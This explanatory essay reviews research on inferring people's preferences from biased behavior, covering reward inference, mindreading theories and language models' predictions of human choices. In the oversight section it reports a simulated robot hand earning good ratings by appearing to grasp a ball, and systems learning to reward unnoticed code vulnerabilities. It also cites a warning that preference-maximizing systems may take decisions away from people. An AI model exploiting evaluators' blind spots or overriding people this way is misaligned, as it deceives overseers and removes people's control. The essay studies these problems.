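A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever weight she gives to speed. Her behavior is sensible, but it reveals almost nothing about what she wants. The system's log loss when inferring the weight was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for guessing evenly among the four possible weights. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if she cares little about speed, but swings off the road to overtake the car in front if she cares a lot. The system can therefore infer something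 about her priorities, and its log loss fell to 0.824 for five steps and 0.690 for three. These are about the values one would expect if one of the four weights led to overtaking at five steps and two did at three.

A person's actions reveal her wants only if different wants would have led her to act differently. Chan and colleagues prove that the difference between how much rational and noisily rational people reveal can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that one action has a positive reward θ and the other has a reward of zero. A rational person always takes the first action, so her choices give no further information about θ. A noisily rational person with α = 1 takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 73% when θ is 1 and 88% when θ is 2. An observer who sees enough of her choices can work out θ from how often she takes the action with zero reward.

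The driving result depends on the system having an exact figure for how far ahead the driver plans, and the simulated drivers are much simpler than real ones. A second inference method, which returns a single best estimate, also recovered the driver's priorities better when she was short-sighted, but the researchers started its search from the correct answer. The estimate from the seven-step driver was far from her true priorities, yet a car that followed it scored 0.856 in the same merging task, where the ideal path scores one and driving straight ahead at constant speed scores zero. A system can therefore infer someone's priorities wrongly and still perform fairly well in the situation where it observed her, because the error may matter only in other situations.

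### Two sets of physics

The simulated people in these experiments have biases that a researcher wrote down in advance. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) instead tried to learn a person's mistaken beliefs from her behavior. They assumed she plans well but is wrong about how her actions affect the world, like someone who skids because she brakes on ice as if the road were dry.

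Reddy and colleagues' system keeps one model of the real physics, which it knows or learns separately, and another of the person's internal dynamics, meaning what she expects to happen when she acts. To infer her internal dynamics, they first gave her tasks whose goals were known, and looked for the physics under which her actions would have been nearly optimal. Recording what follows each action wouldn't be enough, because what she expected may never have happened.

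Inferring what a person believes her actions do takes more than one task. If she always pursues the same target, her actions are consistent with a belief that every action leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different goals. They also tried a version that assumes she expects only results that some action could really produce, which helped when her beliefs were close to the truth.

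Once the system has learned a person's internal dynamics, it can use them to infer the person's goals in a new task. In a grid world with simulated users, standard reward inference failed because it assumed that the users knew the real dynamics. Inference with the learned internal dynamics recovered accurate rewards. Learning the rewards and the mistaken beliefs at the same time worked much worse, which is consistent with a proof that behavior alone is not enough to separate what people want from how they err.

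Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people, but used it to assist them rather than to infer their rewards. The participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed and played as though they underestimated gravity. The system searched for physics settings under which their play would be closer to optimal, and the settings it found had a slower game speed than the real one.

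The system then used both models to help players. When a player pressed a key, it computed where the lander would have gone under the physics the player assumed, then chose the action that would come closest to that result under the real physics. The rate of successful landings rose significantly, and players crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

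This only works if the system uses the player's beliefs about the physics to infer what she wants, and the real physics to choose the action. If it used the real physics for both, it would assume that she meant exactly what she pressed. If it used her beliefs for both, it would expect the key press to work as she expected. Either way, it would pass on her mistake and the lander would crash.

The experiment doesn't establish what the players believed. They may have known how fast the lander would fall but reacted too slowly, which would also look closer to optimal in a slower game. Assistance also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which might help any player. Reddy and colleagues compared assisted play with unassisted play, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from modeling the players' beliefs correctly.

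### How errors in the human model become errors in the reward

No model of a person will be exactly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much an error in the human model distorts the inferred reward. It measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the true probability of each action with the probability the model gives it. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's, averaged over what the person really does. It is zero for a perfect model and becomes very large if the model treats something the person often does as almost impossible. If a café-lover enters the doughnut shop 60% of the time, a model that predicts 50% has a divergence of 0.02, and one that predicts 10% has a divergence of 0.75.

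Their first result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. One can always construct a person who differs from the model by as little as one likes in every situation, yet leads the system to infer a reward whose squared error is more than half of the largest possible. The construction changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions the system observes. A few exact angles make up almost none of a continuous range, so the change hardly affects the divergence between the person and the model. But the system chooses the reward that makes the observed actions most probable, so those few angles determine its answer.

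A real person is unlikely to have biases at precisely those points. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that rules out such cases, and found one called strong log-concavity. It requires that, for every action, the logarithm of its probability curves downward as the reward parameters vary, by at least some amount c. The curve then has a single peak, and a small error in the model can move the peak only a little. Under this condition,

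average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

so halving the divergence halves the limit on the error. The condition fails if someone who comes to prefer chocolate to vanilla as the reward for chocolate rises goes back to vanilla when it rises further. This sounds odd, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

They also derive limits on the divergence for particular biases, but these can be very loose. Suppose the person has a discount factor of 0.95 and the system assumes 0.99, with four possible actions and rewards no larger than one. The formula then guarantees only that the divergence is at most 640. A smaller bias has a smaller limit, but the limit gives little idea of how large the error will be.

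Most of the experiments used simulated people. Some were short-sighted, some were wrong about the physics of a grid world or of Lunar Lander, and others were still learning to play. In each case, small errors in the model of the person coincided with small errors in the inferred reward.

For a more realistic test, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. Like the players in the earlier study, these people did not allow enough for gravity, and they often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The system had to infer the players' intended landing sites, which the researchers already knew. The researchers first gave it a model of a nearly optimal player, then mixed in more and more of the imitation program. As the model of the players improved, the system estimated the landing sites more accurately.

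This is encouraging, but the researchers could move the model toward the right answer because they already had the imitation program. Someone trying to improve a model of people does not know which direction to move it. The result is also compatible with the finding that a noisily rational model can do worse than the prior, because Hong and colleagues show that a small error in the model usually does little harm, while Chan and colleagues show that the standard model can be far from a biased person.

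### Feedback on what the evaluator thinks happened

People also show what they want by rating what an AI system does, and developers use such ratings to train language models. The ratings depend on what people believe the system did. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watched videos and sometimes gave good ratings because the hand seemed to be grasping a ball when it was only in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that a system should treat such a rating as a judgment of the behavior the evaluator believed she saw. The system would then learn that people want the ball grasped, whereas if it treated the rating as a judgment of what really happened, it would learn to hold its hand in front of the ball.

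The theory describes a behavior by a list of features. The behavior's true value to an evaluator is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much she likes it. Her rating is the same sum over the features she believes are present. In one example, she rates code that may be simple or valid and may contain a security vulnerability or a syntax error. One block is valid but has a vulnerability she doesn't notice, so her rating counts only its validity.

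If a person rating code never notices vulnerabilities, her ratings are the same whether she hates them or loves them. Even a system with a perfect model of her beliefs can't determine which, and it may reward vulnerable code. Lang and Forré show that rating one more block of code solves this if she notices the vulnerability in it. Suppose two valid blocks contain the same vulnerability, but she notices it only in the second, and she rates the first 2 and the second −3. A system with a correct model of what she noticed can infer that validity is worth 2 to her and a vulnerability −5, so the true value of the first block is also −3. If the system instead assumes she saw everything, it can only treat the different ratings of identical blocks as noise.

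Evaluators can therefore miss a problem many times without making their ratings useless. In general, the system can recover the true values if the features of every possible behavior are a weighted combination of the features that evaluators believe they saw. Evaluators must at least sometimes recognize each kind of problem that matters.

This unrealistically assumes that the system has correct information about which features matter to people and what people believe. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model instead. One would describe what happened according to the system's own world model, and another would describe what the evaluator thinks happened. Developers would train a linear readout to predict the evaluator's ratings from the second representation, then apply it to the first. The system would learn what people value from the ratings, but score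 outcomes using its own representation of what happened.

Lang and Forré have not tested this, and they call the second representation the most speculative part of the proposal. They suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, fine-tuning it, or using a version from earlier in training that might miss similar things. But a prompt may change only the model's outputs and not its internal representations. The second representation would then still contain the vulnerability that the evaluator missed, and the readout would learn to associate her good rating with vulnerable code. The first representation can also fail. If the system misses the same vulnerabilities as the evaluator, it will give vulnerable code a good score even when it has learned correctly that she dislikes vulnerabilities.

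## Telling a mistake from a preference

Calling a person or a system biased requires a standard of correctness. One can check lengths with a tape measure, speeds with a radar gun, and probabilities by counting how often the event happens, all without asking the person whose judgment is in question.

Wants are harder to check. Suppose the woman who asked for a 90 cm plank had measured the gap and knew it was 100 cm. Measuring it again wouldn't show whether she made a mistake, because she may want some clearance. An observer would have to know what she wants, and the main evidence for that is her behavior, which includes her mistakes.

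In the noisily rational model, a person's worse choices count as slips. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists derive the same choice probabilities by assuming that people never slip. In their model, each option also has a momentary appeal that the person feels but the observer can't see, and she always picks what is best at that moment.

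Suppose a man drinks tea on 73% of mornings and coffee on the rest. If the coffee mornings are mistakes, an assistant that always brings tea improves on his own choices. If he really wanted coffee on those mornings, the same assistant brings the wrong drink 27% of the time. Both explanations give the same probabilities for his choices, so no record of those choices can favor one over the other.

### Many explanations of the same behavior

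In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show the extent of this ambiguity by imagining an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation, and so can predict her perfectly. They ask whether the observer can divide her behavior into a reward function that represents her wants and a planner that contains all her biases.

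Suppose a woman always eats lunch at a vegetarian café unless her route passes a doughnut shop, in which case she always goes into the doughnut shop. At least four explanations fit this behavior.

| How she plans | What she wants | How to help her |
|---|---|---|
| Sensibly, but gives in to temptation nearby | Lunch at the café | Suggest routes that avoid the doughnut shop |
| Always takes the best action | To do exactly what she does | Leave her alone |
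| Always takes the worst action | To do anything except what she does | Stop her |
| Ignores what she wants | Nothing | Nothing helps or harms her |

The argument starts from the claim that her behavior is compatible with any set of wants. This is true because, for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and outputs her actual behavior.

A system that can't rule out anything a person might want can't act safely on her behalf. Whatever it does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some possible reward function. With two options, for example, the best it can do is toss a coin, which limits its expected loss to half the difference in reward between the good option and the bad one.

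The usual way to choose among many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. They argue that the last three explanations in the table are close to the minimum length. Each needs only a program for her behavior and a few extra lines, such as a rule that gives a reward of one for doing what she does and zero for anything else. No explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for her behavior, because running the planner on the reward function produces that behavior.

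They also show that every explanation has a reversed twin of about the same length. Reversing the first explanation in the table means changing the sign of every reward and having the planner change the signs back before it plans. The woman now most wants to avoid the café, but she acts to get the opposite of what she wants. There is no general reason for the intended version to be shorter, since a program that picks the lowest score is as short as one that picks the highest.

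Both results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the intended explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, like flipping a sign, have short programs. This requirement is fair, although there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

Their remaining premise is that the intended explanation is much longer than the shortest one. They call this a conjecture and give three reasons for it. First, the intended explanation has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what counts as irrational, so the explanation needs information that the behavior doesn't contain. Third,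 philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple rule without finding one.

These reasons show that the intended explanation is long, but the shortest program for her behavior must also be long, because it has to reproduce the same effects on chocolate and wine. If the brain really works by passing wants through a flawed planner, the shortest program might contain both the wants and the planner. Critics have also objected that the argument would apply equally to physics, where a "law" that just lists every event fits the data as well as a real law does.

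The conjecture is therefore weakly supported, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the intended explanation were among the shortest, its reversed version would be about as short and would imply giving the opposite help.

### What could settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as sensible planning. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions. For example, one might assume that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random. That assumption rules out the reversed explanation, but not the one in which she always takes the best action.

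An observer can infer more about a person's preferences if it assumes more about how she chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning and whose mistakes lose her less and less reward on average. If the observer assumes only this, it can in general infer which action she prefers in each situation, but not how she ranks the others. If it assumes that she is noisily rational, it can estimate her whole reward function with a guaranteed limit on the error, but that assumption is often false.

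An observer could also ask her. If she says she regrets the doughnuts, that is good evidence that she wanted the café, provided she usually knows what she wants and says so honestly. The observer has to assume this because her answer is also behavior, and a planner that ignores what she wants could produce the same words.

This is a reasonable assumption, but people's judgments about their own choices can be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risky choices much like the one with 3,000 and 4,000. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one answer.

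An observer could also look at how a person reaches her decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. If she called because she worked out from her cards that she would probably win, she wants the money. If she called because she judged from Bob's confidence that she would probably lose, she wants him to win. Both methods lead to the same call, but the observer could tell them apart by inspecting the steps. With a real brain, the observer would first have to know which activity represents her chance of winning.

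Experiments can also help, within limits. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail. Suppose she notices every failure but only 80% of successes. An option that succeeds half the time seems to her to succeed 40% of the time, so she chooses exactly as an unbiased user would if the real rate were 40%. An observer who sees only her choices and doesn't know the real success rates can only guess whether she is biased. Making the option fail on purpose doesn't help, because both users see failures correctly.

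The result is different for confirmation bias, in which the user tends to mistake failures for successes when she trusts an option. If the observer makes that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives it up, but a biased user who is confident enough keeps choosing it. However, Biechy and colleagues assume that every user wants success. An observer who doubted this could explain the biased user's persistence by supposing that she likes the option.

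### Learning a bias from many tasks

A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this case to show why it matters which bias a model assumes. A noisily rational model can't distinguish whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A model that attributes the delay to impatience might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant might then delete her draft so that she could write it again.

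Shah and colleagues asked whether a system could learn how someone plans by watching her do many tasks. The system would have to assume that she plans the same way in all of them, which is a strong assumption because people may have different biases in different tasks. This assumption also doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, so Shah and colleagues added one of two others: either the system knows what she wants in some of the tasks, or she plans close to optimally.

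They tested this on simulated people moving around small grids in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards. One planned optimally, and the other five were biased: two discounted the future hyperbolically, one was short-sighted, and two were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each of the six also had a noisy version.

The system received behavior from 8,000 tasks. In one method, it also received the rewards for 7,000 of them, trained a neural network to plan as the person did, and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. In the other method, it started without any known rewards, trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, and then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior. The score was the share of the maximum reward that one would collect by planning optimally for the inferred rewards.

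| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the bias gained seven to ten percentage points over assuming noisy rationality. The last row comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's point. When the system did not start from an optimal planner, it learned almost nothing about what people wanted, yet it predicted their actions better. For the optimal person, it correctly predicted 72.4% of actions in new grids, compared with 63.6% when it started from an optimal planner.

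The neural network was also an imprecise planner. For the simulated person who planned optimally, an exact planning method scored 98.1%, while the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%. The exact method outscored both learned planners even for the five biased people without noise, although it did badly on most of the noisy ones. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from imprecise planning outweighed the gain from learning the bias, and recommended combining learning with existing knowledge of human biases. Their simulated people were also mostly good at the task, so starting from an optimal planner suited them, but it might not suit real people on tasks they do badly.

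Better prediction is therefore weak evidence that a system has correctly separated wants from mistakes. For example, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences and decision flaws to language models' choices at the same time. This generally predicts new choices better than assuming that the models pursue their intended preferences optimally. The result suggests that the assumption is wrong, but a different division between preferences and flaws could still be the correct one.

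### Acting on a simplified picture

Mistakes about facts are easier to separate from preferences, because an observer can check the facts. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman who would rather get her coffee at a bakery than at a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard reachable only through an unlocked building. She thinks of all the buildings as obstacles, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the unlocked building will infer she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

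Rane and colleagues solve this by inferring her wants and her picture of the situation together, much as Evans and colleagues' program inferred preferences and beliefs. Rane and colleagues tested this on simulated people in three mazes, each with a pink and a yellow goal. The mazes contained blocks with lighter squares that people could walk through, but some simulated people treated whole blocks as solid. In the hardest case, someone who preferred the pink goal could reach it without these shortcuts in only one maze, and went to the yellow goal in the other two. A system that inferred only wants concluded with confidence that she preferred yellow. The system that also inferred her picture of the maze correctly concluded that she preferred pink.

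The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% correctly said she preferred pink, and in the other three at least 98% were right. Across the four cases, people's average answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint system's and at 0.757 with those of the system that inferred only wants. Four cases are too few to say much about the size of that difference.

The instructions also helped participants with the assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann consider essential, by telling them that each person always goes to her preferred goal if she thinks she can reach it, and that she may not notice the shortcuts. The joint system similarly had only two possible pictures to consider. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that such a hard-coded list would be inadequate in real settings, where people can simplify a situation in countless ways.

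### Is loss aversion a mistake?

Many people give losses more weight than equal gains, which psychologists call loss aversion. Suppose a woman gives losses double weight, and someone offers her a coin toss in which she wins $150 or loses $100. The toss pays $25 on average, but she values it at 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2 × 100, or −25, so she refuses.

If losing $100 would feel twice as bad to her as winning $100 would feel good, refusing the bet may be sensible. If she overestimates how much losing would hurt, she is predicting her feelings wrongly, and we could check this by asking her how she feels after real losses. But her answer might not show whether refusing is a mistake, because she may care about keeping what she has regardless of how she would feel afterwards, just as people care about keeping promises even when breaking them would never upset them.

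Her other choices can reveal a conflict without showing which choice is wrong. If she could take a hundred of these tosses as a package, she would have less than a 2% chance of losing money overall, and she should accept even if she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. Yet if someone offers her the same tosses one at a time, she refuses every one. The refusals are mistakes if she cares only about her final total, but they may not be if each loss spoils her day.

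Chan and colleagues could count a different weight on losses as a bias because they had decided what their simulated people really wanted. With real people, economists have to judge whether it is a bias. Reck and Seibold (2026) study how to measure welfare when people judge outcomes against a reference point, as loss-averse people do. They show that whether this way of judging is a bias determines which effects of a policy count toward welfare. Their formulas therefore combine quantities researchers can estimate from behavior with an explicit normative judgment.

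In one analysis of German workers, who treat the official retirement age as a reference point when they decide when to stop working, raising that age slightly improved welfare, but the effects of paying people to retire later were ambiguous.

An assistant that manages the woman's savings faces the same choice. It can predict that she will refuse the coin toss without deciding whether her refusal is a mistake, but it has to decide before it can invest for her. Giving losses double weight serves her well if that weight reflects her values, but repeats her error if it doesn't. Ignoring the extra weight may override something she values. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system that tries to maximize a person's reward and regards her as irrational can gain by taking decisions away from her.

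## Whether predicting an error requires sharing it

An assistant could use two methods to predict that a loss-averse woman will refuse a bet on a coin toss. It could store the rule that she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, and calculate what the bet is worth to her. Or, if it weighs losses the same way, it could imagine being offered the bet and see what it would choose. The second method requires no knowledge of how people treat losses, as long as the assistant treats them the same way.

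One could argue that a system that learns to predict people well must share their errors. The easiest way to predict a mind is to give the same input to a similar mind, and a mind similar enough to predict human errors would make those errors itself. If this is right, it will be hard to build a robot that models a wide range of human misjudgments without making any of them.

### Using one mind to predict another

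The argument's first premise comes from a debate about mindreading, the philosophers' term for working out what other people believe, want and will do. The traditional view is that people do this by applying a largely unconscious theory of how minds work. The modern alternative, simulation theory, is that people use their own minds as models of other people's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), this alternative dates from 1986, when Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each argued for it. Alvin Goldman later became an influential defender.

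Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, reject simulation theory but explain it with a comparison. An engineer can predict how a new plane will behave by calculating from aerodynamic theory or by testing a model of the plane in a wind tunnel. Similarly, a chess player can predict her opponent's move by imagining that she has the opponent's pieces and deciding what to play. Her decision-making system normally turns her own beliefs and desires into actions. To make the prediction, she feeds it pretend beliefs and desires and treats the resulting decision as a forecast. Simulation theorists call this running the system off-line.

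Off-line simulation is also the obvious reply to the argument that someone must share an error to predict it. A chess player can simulate her opponent's decision to attack her queen without attacking it herself. Similarly, if a woman wrongly believes that her key is in a box, an observer can pretend to share that belief and predict that she will go to the box, while still believing that the key is in a drawer.

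The reply works well for false beliefs, because they are inputs that a simulator can temporarily replace, but less well for errors in how a mind processes its inputs. The pedestrians in Wessels and Oberfeld's experiment judged when accelerating cars would arrive as if the cars would keep a constant speed. A robot can predict their judgments by simulation only if it has a process that ignores acceleration in the same way. If the robot has no other way to judge arrival times, it will also use that process to decide when to cross the road.

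Predicting an error by simulation requires a process that makes the error, but the predictor doesn't have to rely on that process for its own answers. For example, the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal but look unequal. Someone who has measured them can use how they look to her to predict what a friend will say, and use her measurements to cut planks to match them.

However, keeping one's own view separate from a simulation is difficult. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person simulating someone else has to suppress her own beliefs and often fails. For example, people tend to assume that others know what they know. Simulation theorists count these egocentric errors as evidence for their theory. In these cases, the predictor's own view distorts the prediction. The argument that predictors must share errors is about the reverse, where a simulated error distorts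 the predictor's own view, and egocentric errors don't show how often that happens.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that people use the same mechanism to have a mental state and to recognize it in others. Huntington's disease can damage a person's ability to feel disgust. People with this damage also have trouble recognizing disgust in faces, even though they can perceive faces and know what disgust is. They can still recognize it from other visual cues, so people seem to have at least two ways to detect someone's disgust, only one of which requires the ability to feel it.

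It is also unclear whether simulation requires the fewest extra resources. Simulation theorists say it does, because people already have a decision-making system and don't need to store a theory of other minds as well. Stich and Nichols reply that a simulator needs extra machinery to feed in pretend beliefs and to interpret the resulting decision as a prediction. People who use a theory already have the machinery they need, because they also apply theories to physical objects. The comparison may be different for a language model, which has been trained on an enormous amount of text about what people do, so knowledge of people may require few extra resources.

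Language models may also be too unlike people to simulate them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to simulation theory by arguing that if he pretended to be a suspension bridge in the wind, what he imagined would depend on his knowledge of physics. Heal and Goldman replied that a person can simulate another person without a theory because the two are alike, unlike a person and a bridge. A language model is closer to a person than a bridge is, since it learned from human writing, but it may not process a problem the way a person does.

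### Sharing an error without foreseeing it

Stich and Nichols's main objection to simulation theory is that people often fail to predict errors they would make themselves. If people predicted each other by simulation, they should be able to predict quirks of the human mind that they don't know about, just as a wind tunnel can reveal an effect the engineer has never heard of. If they used a theory, their predictions would go wrong wherever the theory was incomplete.

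In one experiment that Stich and Nichols describe, people bought $1 tickets for an office lottery. The seller handed some buyers a ticket and let others choose one. On the morning of the draw, the seller tried to buy the tickets back. People who were handed a ticket asked for an average of $1.96, while those who chose their own asked for $8.67. Stich described the two situations to large undergraduate classes on several occasions and asked the students what price they would want. Almost none of them predicted the difference.

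In another experiment, shoppers judged the quality of several identical garments, such as nightgowns or pairs of pantyhose. They strongly preferred the ones furthest to the right. When the experimenters asked whether position had affected their choice, almost all denied it.

People usually demand more for an object they own than they would pay to get it. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein found that owners overestimated what buyers would offer, and buyers underestimated what owners would demand. Both groups apparently started from their own valuation and did not adjust it enough. A buyer would probably have demanded the higher price if she had owned the object, so she fails to predict a bias she shares.

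Young children show the same gap when their own reasoning is correct, making an inference without expecting another child to make it. In experiments that Stich and Nichols cite, a child saw that a container held only chocolate nuts, then heard an experimenter say he had moved one item into a bag. Four-year-olds could infer that the bag contained a chocolate nut. But when another child had seen and heard the same things, most of them said the other child did not know what was in the bag.

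Simulation theorists can attribute some of these failures to wrong inputs to the simulation. Imagining that one owns a mug may not have the same effect as owning it, just as a wind tunnel gives the wrong answer if the model plane has the wrong wings. What people know can also affect how they run a simulation. Stich and Nichols came to accept this, conceding part of Heal's reply in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (1997). *Rethinking Co-cognition* lists as a point of agreement that such failures cannot settle which account of mindreading is correct.

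Heal's own version of simulation theory is more limited. She thinks people can simulate each other's reasoning when one thought makes sense in light of another. For example, they can predict that someone who wants sushi and believes a certain restaurant delivers it will decide to call. They cannot simulate the effects of a drug this way, so to predict those effects they have to know what the drug does. If biases such as a preference for the garment on the right are more like the effects of a drug than like reasoning, simulation will not help to predict them.

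Whichever account is right, the people in these experiments failed to foresee a bias that they had, or would have had in the other person's place. Sharing a bias is therefore not enough to predict it. The first premise of the argument is about a similar mind with the same input, but a predictor usually has only a description of the other person's situation.

A system doesn't need to share a bias to predict it, either. Wessels and Oberfeld's formula predicts how far pedestrians will overestimate arrival times, and a music encoder predicts which noise listeners will miss, but neither makes the error itself. However, each covers only one kind of error, which researchers had to measure first. A language model has to predict people in many situations that no one has measured, so the models that predict people best could still be those that share most human errors.

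### Language models that expect people to be rational

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared five models' predictions with people's choices in 9,831 problems. At least 15 people had chosen between the two gambles in each problem. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, all date from 2024 or earlier and had gone through post-training.

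The researchers asked each model what a participant would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions.

Predicting that people will choose the option with the higher expected value sometimes fails. Most people prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, although the gamble has an expected value of 3,200. When the choice is between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, the expected values are 750 and 800, and most people choose the second, as predicted.

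GPT-4o followed the same rule when the researchers told it to make the choice itself, with a correlation of 0.90, so its predictions of other people were much like its own choices. This resembles the robot that measures the gap correctly and assumes that the woman does too. On these gambles, GPT-4o mostly avoided people's departures from the rule and also failed to predict many of them.

The scoring exaggerates the difference somewhat. With step-by-step reasoning, the models gave the same answer every time, so each prediction was all or nothing, while the human data were proportions. If 60% of people choose a gamble, "the gamble" is the best guess about any one of them, but the scoring counts it as a prediction that everyone will choose it. But when Liu and colleagues asked the models to estimate the proportions directly, the correlations with expected value were only slightly lower.

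GPT-4 Turbo was the study's best predictor of people's choices. Reasoning raised its correlation with those choices only from 0.60 to 0.64, but raised its correlation with the expected-value rule from 0.41 to 0.93. Without reasoning, the model appeared to ignore the probabilities altogether in some problems, so it made many errors, but often not the ones people make.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose. It predicted less rational choices for monkeys than for people, and the monkey predictions were closer to what people had chosen than its predictions for people were. GPT-4o may therefore be able to represent departures from expected value but not predict them for people. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that more random predictions come closer to human choices because those choices are themselves variable.

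A second experiment reversed the task. A person chooses one of several bags of candy, and an observer judges how much she likes a certain candy in that bag. For example, giving up two other candies for it suggests a stronger preference than giving up one. Earlier researchers had asked people to rank 47 such choices by how strongly they indicated a preference. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. In a version with electric shocks instead of candies, the correlation was 0.87.

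People's rankings were close to those of a mathematical model that treats the chooser as noisily rational. People thus seem to depart from rational choice themselves but interpret others as nearly rational. Liu and colleagues cite further evidence from a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, which found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than those others really are. When people avoid risks, they predict that others will avoid them too, but less strongly.

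GPT-4o may have learned how people think others choose instead of how people actually choose. If so, it is subject to a human bias, because it mispredicts people's choices in the same direction as people do. But Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the choices in the 9,831 problems, so they could not check whether people and GPT-4o make errors on the same problems.

### What post-training does to predictions of people

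Post-training might have led the models in this study to expect rational behavior. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested this kind of explanation by comparing 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games.

In one game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that lost value with each round. In another, a buyer decided 20 times whether to trust a seller who profited from every sale, whatever the quality of the product. The others were a price negotiation and two classic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, which people played ten times in a row. The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of the game so far. They then measured the probability the model assigned to each possible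 decision as the next word, and correlated these probabilities with what the person did.

The base model did better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22. Prompt format did not explain this gap, since base models still won about five times as often when both models received identical text. Telling the models to predict what a human would do also made little difference. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 105 to 3 with that instruction and 101 to 5 without it.

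However, post-trained models were better at predicting games that people played only once, by 57 to 14, and choices between lotteries, by 62 to 28. They also did better in the first round of the longer games but worse in later rounds. In bargaining, for example, they won 61 to 32 in the first round and lost 82 to 4 in later rounds.

Shapira and colleagues think that post-training pushes a model toward behavior that people approve of, such as cooperation and fairness. This helps the model predict people when they behave roughly as game theory recommends. In the one-off games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the game-theoretic solution, and post-trained models' predictions were closer to that solution than base models' were. But in longer games, people bluff, retaliate and respond to what the other player did earlier.

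The mathematics of post-training shows how this could happen. In a common form of it, developers train a model to produce answers that raters reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. In theory, the best possible result gives each answer x a probability proportional to

π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

where π₀(x) is the base model's probability for the answer, r(x) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that people reject a certain unfair offer 30% of the time and that the base model predicts this correctly. If accepting earns one more point of reward than rejecting and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of "accept" by e², or about 7.4. The model now gives rejection a probability of only 5.5%. (The figures are invented.) It predicts people worse, but nothing in the calculation requires it to have lost or changed any belief about the game or the player.

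Base models may also have done better because they are better at detecting patterns in a record of earlier moves, since their training consists entirely of continuing texts. A model doesn't need to share a player's sense of fairness to predict that she will reject a fourth low offer after rejecting three. Shapira and colleagues leave open which feature of the longer games gives base models their advantage. They tested only models with public weights, and the people in their data were playing against language models without knowing this for certain.

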